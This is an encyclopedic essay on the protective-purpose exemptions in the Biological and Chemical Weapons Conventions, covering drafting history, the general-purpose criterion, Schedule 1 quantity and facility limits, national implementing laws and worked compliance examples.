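# Protective-purpose exemptions in chemical and biological weapons treaties

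## What the two treaties ban and why they leave room for protection

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, whether a government laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium depends on the purpose, and on whether the type and amount of material make sense for that purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount of the anthrax bacterium to test a vaccine, but its government breaches the treaty if the laboratory keeps the same bacterium to fill a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats poisons such as nerve agents in a similar way, and adds fixed limits on how much of the most dangerous ones a state may hold.

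A protective exemption is the part of a weapons ban that lets a state hold or make small amounts of a banned agent to develop defences. Governments have relied on it openly. Goldblat's overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) records that the United States announced the destruction of its whole stockpile of biological and toxin weapons "except for small quantities for laboratory defensive research purposes". No other state had made a comparable announcement when he wrote.

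### Agents and defences

An agent is a microbe, toxin or toxic chemical that could serve as a weapon. The microbes include bacteria, viruses and fungi. The 1972 convention does not define biological agents, so Goldblat uses a 1970 World Health Organization report, which describes them as agents that take effect by multiplying inside a person, animal or plant. Some spread from one victim to the next, but others, such as anthrax, hardly pass between people. Toxins are poisons that living things produce. They cannot reproduce, so a dose harms only those it reaches. Toxic chemicals, such as nerve agents and mustard gas, also harm the body by chemical action, but most are manufactured and do not come from any organism. Toxins fall under both conventions because they are also chemicals.

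The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes biological weapons as generally having two parts, an agent and a mechanism to deliver it. A bomb built to scatter bacteria has no civilian use, but the bacteria often do, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from the agent.

Defensive measures work at different stages of an attack. Vaccines prepare the immune system before exposure. Detectors warn that an agent is in the air or water, ideally early enough for people to put on masks and suits, which keep it out of the lungs and off the skin; filters keep it out of buildings and water supplies. After exposure, doctors diagnose the illness and treat it with antibiotics, antitoxins or antidotes, while decontamination teams remove or destroy any agent left on skin, vehicles and ground.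 A good mask stops many agents, but a vaccine against anthrax does not protect against smallpox, so anyone who wants vaccines must decide in advance which agents to prepare for. Biodefence usually means the research, equipment and medicines that protect people against biological weapons.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Goldblat reports that the negotiators took "prophylactic" to cover diagnosis, therapy and immunization, and "protective" to cover masks, clothing, filtration, detection and decontamination. They added that neither word allows a state to keep agents for retaliation or deterrence. A government may therefore hold anthrax to test its vaccine but not to deter an enemy with the threat of a reply in kind, even though soldiers would call both uses defence.

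### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The oldest of the treaties, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, banned only use. Forty-four delegations negotiated it in six weeks at a conference on the arms trade, according to *1925 Geneva Protocol negotiation* (2025), a history on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament. The Protocol condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and binds the parties only "as between themselves" (The Trench, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). A party could still develop, produce and stockpile both kinds of weapon. A number of governments also reserved the right to use them against states outside the Protocol, or in retaliation against a party that broke it, so for those governments the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first against other parties.

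A ban on use alone needs no protective exemption, since everything short of use stays lawful. The exemption became necessary when states set out to ban possession. Talks on this began in earnest in 1968, in a disarmament committee of eighteen nations. Britain and a few other Western countries wanted to deal with biological weapons first, because a joint ban on both kinds looked out of reach. The socialist states and many non-aligned ones objected but later gave way. According to Goldblat, the United States made agreement easier when it decided in November 1969 to renounce biological weapons unilaterally. It extended the decision to toxins the following February and said it would confine its military programmes to research and development for defence. The distinction between forbidden weapons and permitted defence was therefore US policy before it became treaty law.

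The Biological Weapons Convention was, according to UNODA, the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its text does not expressly forbid use. China called this omission a defect when it joined in 1984, and Iran proposed an amendment to correct it in 1996. Many other parties preferred not to reopen the treaty. They argued that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it, and the 1996 review conference declared that use would violate the convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came two decades after the biological treaty, expressly bans use as well as development, production and stockpiling.

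The dates and numbers below for the Protocol come from The Trench, those for the biological convention from UNODA, and those for the chemical convention from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

| Treaty | What it bans | Opened for signature | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Use in war of chemical and biological weapons | 17 June 1925 | 8 February 1928 | 147 |
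| Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 189 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The same for chemical weapons, and their use | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 193 |

SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* says the Biological Weapons Convention has 190 parties. UNODA's figure of 189 seems more reliable because it agrees with CBW Events (2025), a reporting service on the treaty meetings, which lists the latest states to join, Comoros and Kiribati, as the 188th and 189th parties.

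### An inspectorate for one treaty only

The largest difference between the two conventions is that the chemical treaty has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which receives declarations from governments and sends inspectors to check them. Its member states meet every year and elect an Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. According to a summary of the treaty by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, each party must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

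Syria's case illustrates what such a body can and cannot do. Syria joined in October 2013 and filed its first declaration within thirty days. The OPCW judged the declaration incomplete and created a special team to pursue the gaps. It suspended some of Syria's treaty rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after a new government had begun to cooperate. TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that since February 2025 inspectors have repeatedly visited the country to examine sites, take samples, interview witnesses and collect documents. Having an inspectorate did not make the first declaration complete, but it meant that somebody was responsible for investigating the gaps and could still do so more than a decade later.

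The biological convention has nothing comparable. A small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva helps the parties but does not carry out inspections. Governments need not declare which agents they hold, in what amounts or for what use, and they need not declare every laboratory that works on them. Since 1986 they have agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and related matters. Many do not send them. NTI counts 48 reports for 2016, when the convention had well over 170 parties. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Goldblat considers this remedy weak because the complaint must include evidence that few countries can gather, and because a permanent member of the Council can veto any action against itself or an ally.

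The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because stocks of biological agents are hard to track. Inspectors can weigh a stock of a chemical and check it against the records, but microbes multiply, so a stock that is small during a visit may be large later. Goldblat concludes that material accounting, which helps verify other arms agreements, is not practicable for biological agents. NTI adds that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons, so inspectors would have many places to check. Politics has also mattered. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001.

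The parties are now trying again through a working group set up in 2022, which has compliance and verification among its seven topics and is due to report to the 2027 review conference. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that, by one calculation, about nine-tenths of the chairman's draft was agreed as of the August 2026 session, but most of the disputes concerned the remaining tenth. The group works by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Five negotiating days remained after the August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) lists them as 7 to 11 December 2026.

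Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, accepts that the convention lacks institutions and formal verification but disagrees with the common view that it is weak. Many people had feared that biological weapons would become widespread over the past half-century, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit for the fact that they did not. He may be right, though the evidence is weaker than it would be for chemical weapons, because without inspections observers can count only the programmes that came to light and have to guess at the others.

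### Why the bans are not total

Negotiators could in principle have banned all possession of the agents. This simpler rule would have been easier to police, because any anthrax found in a military laboratory would prove a violation, but it would have failed for two separate reasons.

One reason for allowing protective work is the fear of attack by states that stay outside a treaty or cheat within it. Governments took this seriously enough to attach reservations to the Geneva Protocol that kept open the option of retaliating in kind in those two cases. The 1972 convention removed that option for biological weapons, because its parties undertake never "in any circumstances" to acquire them, even for retaliation. A state that gives up the power to reply in kind still has vaccines, masks and detectors, and it is unlikely to sign a treaty that takes away the means to develop those too. The convention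 also provides for violations. Article VII obliges the parties to assist any member that a violation has exposed to danger, and they could offer little help if none of them had prepared a defence.

The fear has had some basis. Eight states remain outside the biological convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed. OPCW (2025) lists four states outside the chemical convention: Israel, which has signed it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not. Egypt and Israel are the only countries on both lists. Membership does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the biological convention's official records, falsely declared that it had no prohibited agents or weapons. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference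 of the States Parties*, in November 2026, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the chemical convention and accused it of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Moscow has denied such charges. Non-state groups have also carried out attacks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and, according to Goldblat, had been working on biological weapons too.

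The other reason is that most agents also occur in nature, medicine or industry. Anthrax infects cattle and sheep, and its spores survive for years in soil. Hospitals may have to grow a dangerous microbe to diagnose an infection. Doctors inject botulinum toxin, among the most poisonous substances known, to relax muscles in spasm, and chlorine, which armies released as a weapon in the First World War, disinfects drinking water. A ban on possession would put a country in breach whenever its clinics collected samples during an outbreak. It would also conflict with the commitment in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention to the "fullest possible" exchange of biological materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

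These two reasons support different exemptions. The needs of hospitals, farms and factories justify an exemption for peaceful uses, and a treaty could stop there. Only the fear of attack justifies letting a defence ministry handle an agent because it is a weapon. That justification has no natural end, since there will always be a state outside the treaty or a member suspected of breaking it. It also covers the work that looks most like a violation, because a biodefence laboratory, unlike a hospital, has to study how an enemy might spread a disease.

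Goldblat observed that at certain stages defensive preparations "may be indistinguishable from offensive preparations", and that the secrecy around them breeds accusations. A state with an honest programme can therefore attract suspicion that is hard to dispel, while a state with a weapons programme can use the exemption as cover by telling outsiders that its sites, staff and equipment serve a lawful purpose. Whether states can prevent such misuse has been a question throughout the history of both conventions, and most of the evidence comes from the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. The same question has recently arisen over rules that withhold a dangerous artificial intelligence capability from most users but grant it to those who promise to use it for protection.

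## The general-purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention sets out the ban in two numbered paragraphs, one on agents and one on weapons, and the protective exemption appears only in the first. A government can justify a vial of anthrax by citing a vaccine trial, but it cannot use the exemption to justify a bomb.

The paragraph on agents contains the general-purpose criterion, the rule that a state may not hold an agent unless a permitted purpose justifies its type and quantity. In a 2021 note for the United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, Tuzmukhamedov calls it a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. The convention uses this criterion instead of a list of forbidden agents.

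### The paragraph on agents

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* reprints the treaty text with a history of the talks. The treaty commits each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" agents that fail the general-purpose criterion. Tuzmukhamedov takes "never in any circumstances" to mean that the parties gave up reciprocity, the freedom to reply in kind.

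Article I does not list use or research among the activities it prohibits. The 1996 review conference declared that the Convention nonetheless prohibits use, and the 2006 and 2011 conferences repeated this declaration, but the review conferences have not extended the prohibition to research.

The words "of types and in quantities" require a state to justify both what it holds and how much. A laboratory with a good reason to keep anthrax needs a separate reason to keep smallpox, and a reason to keep a few vials does not justify keeping a full tank. Because the text joins the two conditions with "and", a literal reader could argue that a state breaks the rule only when it can justify neither the type nor the quantity. That reading would defeat the ban, since one anthrax vaccine project would justify any amount of anthrax.

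Under the phrase "no justification", an accuser does not have to prove a plan of attack to establish a breach. It is enough to show that a state holds far more of an agent than any vaccine work or equipment test could need. But the treaty does not specify who must supply the justification, in what form, or to whom. Partly for this reason, Goldblat thinks the requirement "does not carry sufficient weight".

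The Convention permits "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The negotiators explained the first two words in a way that excludes retaliation and deterrence, so "protective" is narrower than "defensive" in its ordinary military sense.

"Other peaceful purposes" has no such explanation. Goldblat calls the term unclear and assumes it includes scientific experiments. Tuzmukhamedov finds another example, the prevention of disease, in Article X of the convention. He leaves open whether research on defence against biological weapons counts as a peaceful purpose, but concludes that the convention does not ban it either way.

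### The paragraph on weapons

The second paragraph bans weapons, delivery systems and other equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The test is what the object was designed to do, and the words "justification" and "protective" do not appear in the paragraph. Tuzmukhamedov notes that "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict" together cover wars between states, civil wars and violence short of war.

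The design test has proved hard to apply, although it seems firmer than a purpose test because inspectors can examine objects but not intentions. When Switzerland ratified the convention, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items fall under the paragraph. The United States objected in August 1976 that no state should decide this alone. It interpreted the ban as covering items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the forbidden one, or that their makers intended them to be capable of that use. Goldblat comments that few weapons or pieces of equipment would meet these criteria.

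Governments returned to the wording in the 1990s, during talks on an inspection protocol. The talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft (Dando and Whitby, 2025). A United Nations negotiating text from those talks contains rival definitions of the banned weapons in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. One version would have replaced "designed to use" with "loaded with", which would have excluded empty bombs. Another would have added equipment with special features for loading and using an agent. Delegations also disagreed on whether a definition belonged in an article or an annex.

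### How the wording changed

The drafting began with a British working paper of August 1968, which would have given outsiders more access to research than any later text. Its main passage, quoted in Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, proposed to ban research aimed at producing biological weapons and to give civil medical or health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion. Such research would also have been open to international investigation if required, and to public scrutiny as far as national security and commercial secrets allowed.

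Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a full draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces it. The draft kept the ban on research aimed at production but replaced the access for health authorities with a complaints procedure. If a state believed that an enemy had attacked it with biological weapons, the UN Secretary-General was to investigate without delay. If it only suspected another party of forbidden production or research, it had to complain to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked him to. Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* records that the minister George Thomson told Parliament the draft had no inspections because they would have to be so intrusive that many states would find them politically unacceptable.

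The British test for agents was close to the final one, but it required them to have an "independent peaceful justification". The word "independent", which was later dropped, was perhaps meant to stop a government from excusing a weapons stock by finding a medical use for part of it. The draft did not cover toxins until 1970, when Britain agreed that it should, according to Hansard's *Biological Weapons Toxins*.

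In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies gave up their demand for a joint treaty and proposed one on biological and toxin weapons alone. American and Soviet diplomats then worked out a common text and submitted it on 5 August in two identical versions, which appear in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). They removed the ban on research, the British ban on use and the phrase "never in any circumstances", and added a ban on "development", which the British draft did not mention. Headlines in CBW Events' press archive *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* indicate that Britain refused to sponsor this text and tried to improve it.

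After seven weeks of consultation, twelve countries, now including Britain, submitted a revised draft on 28 September, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971). Three additions to Article I date from this period: "never in any circumstances", "whatever their origin or method of production", and "protective". The General Assembly commended the treaty in December by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining.

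| | British draft, July 1969 | American and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes that justify an agent | "prophylactic or other purposes" | "prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" |
| "Never in any circumstances" | Attached to the ban on use | Absent | Attached to the ban on development and possession |
| Research | Ban on research aimed at production | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
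| Development | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |
| Equipment | Banned if its purpose is to help hostile use | Banned if designed for hostile use | Banned if designed for hostile use |
| Toxins | Not covered | Covered | Covered, whatever their origin |

The September wording added "protective," which mattered for armies because it gave governments a specific term for work such as testing a gas mask against a live agent. Under the August wording, they would have had to call such a test prophylactic or peaceful.

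The omission of "research" had larger effects. Goldblat suggests that the drafters may have left it out because civilian research is hard to distinguish from military research, whether defensive or offensive. The United States also had its own policy to protect, because its 1969 decision allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. Under the final text, a government may study how an agent would perform as a weapon and maintain that it has not begun to develop one. Leitenberg quotes a 1992 New York Academy of Sciences volume that called the distinction between research and development critical for this reason, and adds that governments have never agreed on where the boundary lies.

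The British wording would have solved only part of the problem, because a ban on research "aimed at production" still depends on the researchers' intent, and the drafters of 1969 gave no method for establishing it. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk objected that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, which he thought invited and concealed abuse. Tom Dashiell, who worked on biodefence at the US Defense Department, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to write. Both arguments have merit, but Britain's clause would at least have let a state lodge a complaint about research itself, before anyone had made an agent in quantity. The final treaty offers no clear ground for such a complaint.

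### What the criterion gains and what it costs

The criterion's main advantage is that it does not go out of date. If the treaty had instead listed the microbes that armies knew in 1971, a state could have evaded it by altering one of them or making a new one. Article I prohibits any agent, new or old, that a permitted purpose does not justify. Goldblat concludes that the convention is broad enough to include agents that result from genetic engineering, a technique that barely existed when the negotiators finished. Review conferences have affirmed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments and to both natural and artificially created agents. The criterion also lets hospitals and vaccine makers work with any microbe they need, so the treaty does not have to be amended each time a new disease appears.

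This breadth makes the criterion vague, above all about amounts. States have not agreed on how much of an agent each permitted purpose may require, and since governments need not declare what they hold, nobody can compare one country's practice with another's. Scholars accept that defensive work needs some material, and Leitenberg cites a 1991 remark by Howlett and Simpson that a state may have to keep small amounts to develop defensive equipment. He then asks at what level production would become evidence of a weapons programme, how much testing a defensive programme may include, and which kind of development would show an offensive one. By his account, no government has answered these questions. The review conferences of the 1990s came closest to doing so when they declared that open-air releases of harmful agents breach Article I if they lack a permitted purpose, but this only applies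 the same test to one activity.

Each state also decides for itself whether its biological agents have a justification, and others learn of the decision only if it tells them. The American government did this without outside participation when the treaty took effect. In January 1976, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the President that their own organisations had been in full compliance since the end of December 1975.

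A government that doubts such assurances can ask the Security Council to investigate, but according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, the only such complaint so far came from Russia in 2022 and rested on a debunked theory about laboratories in Ukraine. Leitenberg observes that the United States had for years accused named countries of running offensive programmes without once using the treaty's own procedures. There are therefore almost no rulings on what "justification", the treaty's central term, means. Fifty years after the treaty entered into force, little about the term's meaning is settled beyond the negotiators' explanation.

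### Four cases

The strengths and weaknesses of Article I are easier to see in particular cases.

Hospitals keep frozen pathogen samples to diagnose infections, and military laboratories keep them to test vaccines. The negotiators included diagnosis and immunization among the permitted purposes, so commentators do not dispute that such collections can be lawful. Holding only small amounts supports the owner's claim to a peaceful purpose but does not prove it. Goldblat warns that a country can develop warfare agents in research facilities and then produce them quickly. Because the Convention also bans retaining agents, the owner needs a justification for as long as it keeps the samples. If a government ends its vaccine project and keeps the samples with no other peaceful use for them, it may be in breach.

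Spare fermenters, the vessels in which microbes are grown, may help a vaccine plant respond to an epidemic, but they may also let it switch quickly to weapons production. Article I does not forbid this spare capacity. Its paragraph on agents does not cover empty tanks, and its paragraph on weapons covers equipment designed to *use* agents for hostile purposes, not to grow them. The plant would breach the treaty once it made an agent in a quantity that no permitted purpose could justify, or once its staff used it to develop an agent for a weapon. Until then, the spare tanks are grounds only for suspicion. This is probably the widest gap in the text, because a state can assemble most of what it needs for production before it does anything clearly unlawful.

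A defence ministry might build a single copy of an enemy bomb to learn how its cloud would behave and whether the ministry's detectors would detect it in time. Opinion is divided on whether the Convention allows this. The question became practical in 2001, when it emerged that the CIA had built a model bomblet.

A defender of the project could make two arguments from the Convention's text. First, the ministry designed the copy for a test, not for "hostile purposes". Second, the paragraph on weapons covers only devices for "such agents", meaning agents without a permitted justification, and a small amount of agent for testing detectors may have a permitted justification. Leitenberg reports that the United States considers it permissible to develop an individual munition for defensive testing.

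The argument against extending the protective exemption to weapons starts from Article I, which contains such an exemption for agents but none for weapons. Applying it to both would erase that difference. A working copy of a bomb also has the features of a bomb, whatever its makers plan to do with it, and under the American interpretation of 1976 an item is forbidden if its makers intended it to be capable of hostile use. A doctoral thesis quoted by Leitenberg lists munitions filled with biological agents among the things that a defensive programme cannot easily justify. The stricter reading seems to fit the text better, at least for a device that would work as a weapon. A mock-up that could not disperse an agent, or a laboratory chamber that produces a cloud without any munition, would raise much less difficulty.

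A government that kept a stock of biological agents only to deter attack would violate Article I, even if it sincerely promised never to use them first. The negotiators excluded deterrence and retaliation from the permitted purposes, and the words "never in any circumstances" rule out the excuse that an enemy also has a stockpile. If the government had filled bombs with the agent, it would also violate the paragraph on weapons. Deterrence was, however, the usual reason for keeping chemical weapons at the time. According to the State Department's history, the United States argued that many countries held chemical weapons to deter their use and would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance about other countries.

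### The exemption in national law

Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, so many governments have had to make them crimes under domestic law. France did so in June 1972, although it did not join the convention until 1984. Its representative had abstained in the General Assembly, partly because he thought the international controls inadequate, but he announced a domestic ban. The French law copied the convention's main provisions almost word for word and provided for fines and imprisonment.

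In the United States the main provision is section 175 of title 18 of the United States Code, which comes from the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. It makes developing or possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, which does not require prosecutors to prove that the owner meant to attack anyone. This offence applies to anyone who knowingly possesses such material of a type or in a quantity "not reasonably justified by a prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose".

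The American wording uses "type *or* quantity" where Article I uses "and", which a literal reader might take to mean that both must be unjustified. It also names "bona fide research", which has to fit within "other peaceful purposes" under the convention. Its phrase "reasonably justified" sets a standard that a court can apply, so an individual scientist may have to satisfy a jury, while a government has no equivalent body to satisfy under the convention.

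Congress also extended the protective exemption to delivery systems, which the treaty does not. An official who built one bomblet to test detectors could rely on the American statute in court. But a country cannot change its treaty obligations through its own criminal code. If the stricter reading of Article I is right, the bomblet would put the United States in breach of the convention even though the official had committed no crime.

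## Protective purposes and Schedule 1 limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same general-purpose criterion as the biological treaty but adds numerical limits. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, the convention's strictest list. It may make them only at certain kinds of site and must open those sites to inspectors, except for small laboratories.

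### The definition in Article II

Article II of the Convention defines a chemical weapon as any of three things, "together or separately": a toxic chemical or an ingredient for making one; a munition or device specifically designed to cause harm with such a chemical; and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. An empty shell or a drum of nerve agent can therefore be a chemical weapon on its own.

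A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently through its action on life processes. That covers chlorine, many pesticides and a good number of medicines. These are not weapons if their owner holds them for what the convention calls "purposes not prohibited", and in kinds and amounts that fit those purposes. Article II sorts the permitted purposes into four groups:

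- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protective purposes;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The convention defines protective purposes as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". The word "directly" helps exclude deterrence, whereas the biological treaty uses "protective" without elaboration and only the negotiators' explanation shows that deterrence is excluded. The convention's definition covers a laboratory that exposes a mask filter to nerve agent, but not a general who wants a stock of the same agent to deter an enemy, even if he sincerely believes that the stock keeps his soldiers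 safe. Because the definition also mentions toxic chemicals in general, it covers a fire brigade preparing for a leak at a factory.

NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, points out that the definition combines a test of intent with an objective test of types and quantities, and that the objective test guards against abuse of the intent test. A government can always claim a good intention, but it will struggle to explain why testing masks requires a large stockpile of sarin.

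### Why the drafters added lists and numbers

People applying the objective test can still disagree about how much sarin a mask programme needs, and inspectors need something they can check. The convention therefore has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules, each with its own rules.

Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures"; they do not define what the convention bans. A poison that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if somebody keeps it to attack people. This preserves the breadth of the general-purpose criterion while giving inspectors a shorter list to work from.

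Under NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, a chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if it is lethal or incapacitating enough to serve as a weapon, closely resembles a chemical already on the list, or is used in the final step of making a listed one. Another criterion is that it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that weapons makers could use but that also have legitimate uses. According to an OPCW background paper of October 2025, industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities and Schedule 2 chemicals on a smaller scale.

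The criterion of little or no civilian use probably made a fixed ceiling possible. A one-tonne limit on nerve agents has almost no effect on industry, while the same limit on chlorine would shut down water treatment. A fixed limit is also more practical for chemicals than for microbes, which can multiply between inspections.

### The limits in Part VI

Part VI of the Verification Annex, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, bars a state from producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using Schedule 1 chemicals unless it meets four conditions. The purpose must be research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective. The types and quantities must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for that purpose. The state's total for all these purposes may not exceed one tonne at any time, nor may the amount it acquires for them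 in any year, counting production, transfers from abroad and withdrawals from old weapons stocks.

The list of permitted purposes for Schedule 1 chemicals is shorter than the one in Article II. It omits industry, agriculture and law enforcement, so a police force has no lawful use for these chemicals. The limit on holdings prevents a government from adding a tonne to its store every year. If that were the only limit, the government could still run a production line all year, keeping its staff in practice, by using up or destroying each batch, so the Convention also limits acquisition.

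The one-tonne maximum does not entitle a state to hold that much. A ministry that needs 2 kg but holds 900 kg has broken the rule on justified quantities, even though it is under the limit. But Part VI does not explain how to work out a justified quantity, so below one tonne the rule has much of the vagueness of the biological treaty.

A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility, which the state itself approves. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These limits restrict how fast a later government could use the site to make agents for weapons. Article II of the convention excludes the facility from its definition of chemical weapons production facilities, which states must destroy or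 convert.

Three exceptions allow production elsewhere.

| Site | Purpose | Limit on production | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The state's overall ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities, any number | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year at each | Yes |
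| Laboratories, any number | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year at each | No |

A state can therefore make Schedule 1 chemicals for protection at two sites at most, while it may approve as many medical and research sites as it likes. The exemption for small laboratories expressly leaves out protective work. (Read literally, the text also has no place for a laboratory that makes exactly 100 g, since one rule begins above that figure and the other stops below it.)

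Laboratories covered by the exemption do not report their output to the OPCW, but that output still counts towards the state's one-tonne ceiling, so the OPCW cannot calculate the state's exact total. Twenty such laboratories making 90 g each would produce an unreported 1.8 kg a year. That is a tiny share of a tonne, and the drafters presumably accepted the gap to spare universities and hospitals the paperwork.

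A state may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical only to another party to the convention and only for one of the four purposes, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance and report the quantity, recipient and purpose in a yearly declaration. The one exception to the 30-day rule is for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for medical diagnosis. Governments may give notice as late as the time of transfer if the amount is 5 milligrams or less.

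Operators of declared sites must describe their work before and after doing it. At least 180 days before a new facility opens, the state sends the OPCW its location and a detailed technical description. The state also concludes an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections will run. At least 90 days before each year begins, it declares what each facility expects to produce and for what purpose. Within 90 days after the year ends, it declares what each facility produced and consumed, the most it held at any time, and what remained in store. If a facility sent some of the chemical to another site in the same country, the state must also declare where and how much.

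Inspectors then visit and may install monitoring instruments. Their aims differ between sites. At the smaller facilities, they must check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical. At the single small-scale facility, which can make the most, the stated aim is to verify that the operator has declared the quantities correctly and that the total does not exceed one tonne. A government that made 400 kg there and declared it accurately would pass that check, although it would still have to justify the amount under the general conditions.

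### Two requests for 60 grams

Suppose a defence ministry wants 60 g of a nerve agent in 2027 to test the filters of a new gas mask. A hospital laboratory in the same country wants 60 g of the same agent for medical research on how it damages nerve cells. Neither has made any Schedule 1 chemical before.

The ministry's work is protective, so the exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 g does not apply. The ministry has to make the agent at the country's single small-scale facility or at the one other facility allowed for protective purposes. If the country already has one of these, the government must declare the planned production by early October 2026. By the end of March 2028, it must declare how much the facility made, consumed and still has, including any of the 60 g shipped to the mask laboratory. Inspectors may visit the production site in the meantime. If the country has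 neither facility, it must first send the OPCW a technical description, conclude an inspection agreement and wait at least 180 days. Buying the agent from another state party could be quicker, but both governments would have to give 30 days' notice.

The hospital may make its 60 g in its own laboratory without a declaration to the OPCW or inspections. The general conditions still apply to the state, which must count the amount towards the tonne and be able to justify it. National law may also apply. In Britain, for example, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports to Parliament each year on declarations, inspections and licensing under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (*Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*). If the hospital makes another 50 g later in the year, its total of 110 g will exceed the exemption limit, and the state must approve the laboratory,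 declare it and admit inspectors.

Now suppose the hospital is working on an antidote that the army will issue to soldiers. A doctor would call this medical research, but a lawyer could just as well call it protective, since an antidote to nerve agent is directly related to protection against chemical weapons. If it is protective, the hospital loses the exemption, and the material would appear in the country's declarations. The hospital would also have to get its 60 g from one of the two protective sites, unless the government chose it as the further protective facility.

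The two versions describe the same experiment, with the same agent in the same amount, under different labels. Part VI has no rule for which label prevails when both fit, so a government that prefers privacy has a reason to choose "medical". Officials face more scrutiny under Part VI when they call their work defensive, whereas in most weapons law they gain freedom, which is the usual worry about protective exemptions. The drafters seem to have judged, reasonably, that defence ministries deserve closer attention than hospitals, but the rule depends on governments labelling their own work honestly.

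### Declared sites and inspections

At the end of 2024, 24 states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities between them, according to OPCW (2025). Most therefore had only one. Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 during the year, or 39 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of the ordinary chemical plants that fall outside the schedules. A Schedule 1 inspection took about 21 inspector days on average, compared with about eight for an ordinary plant.

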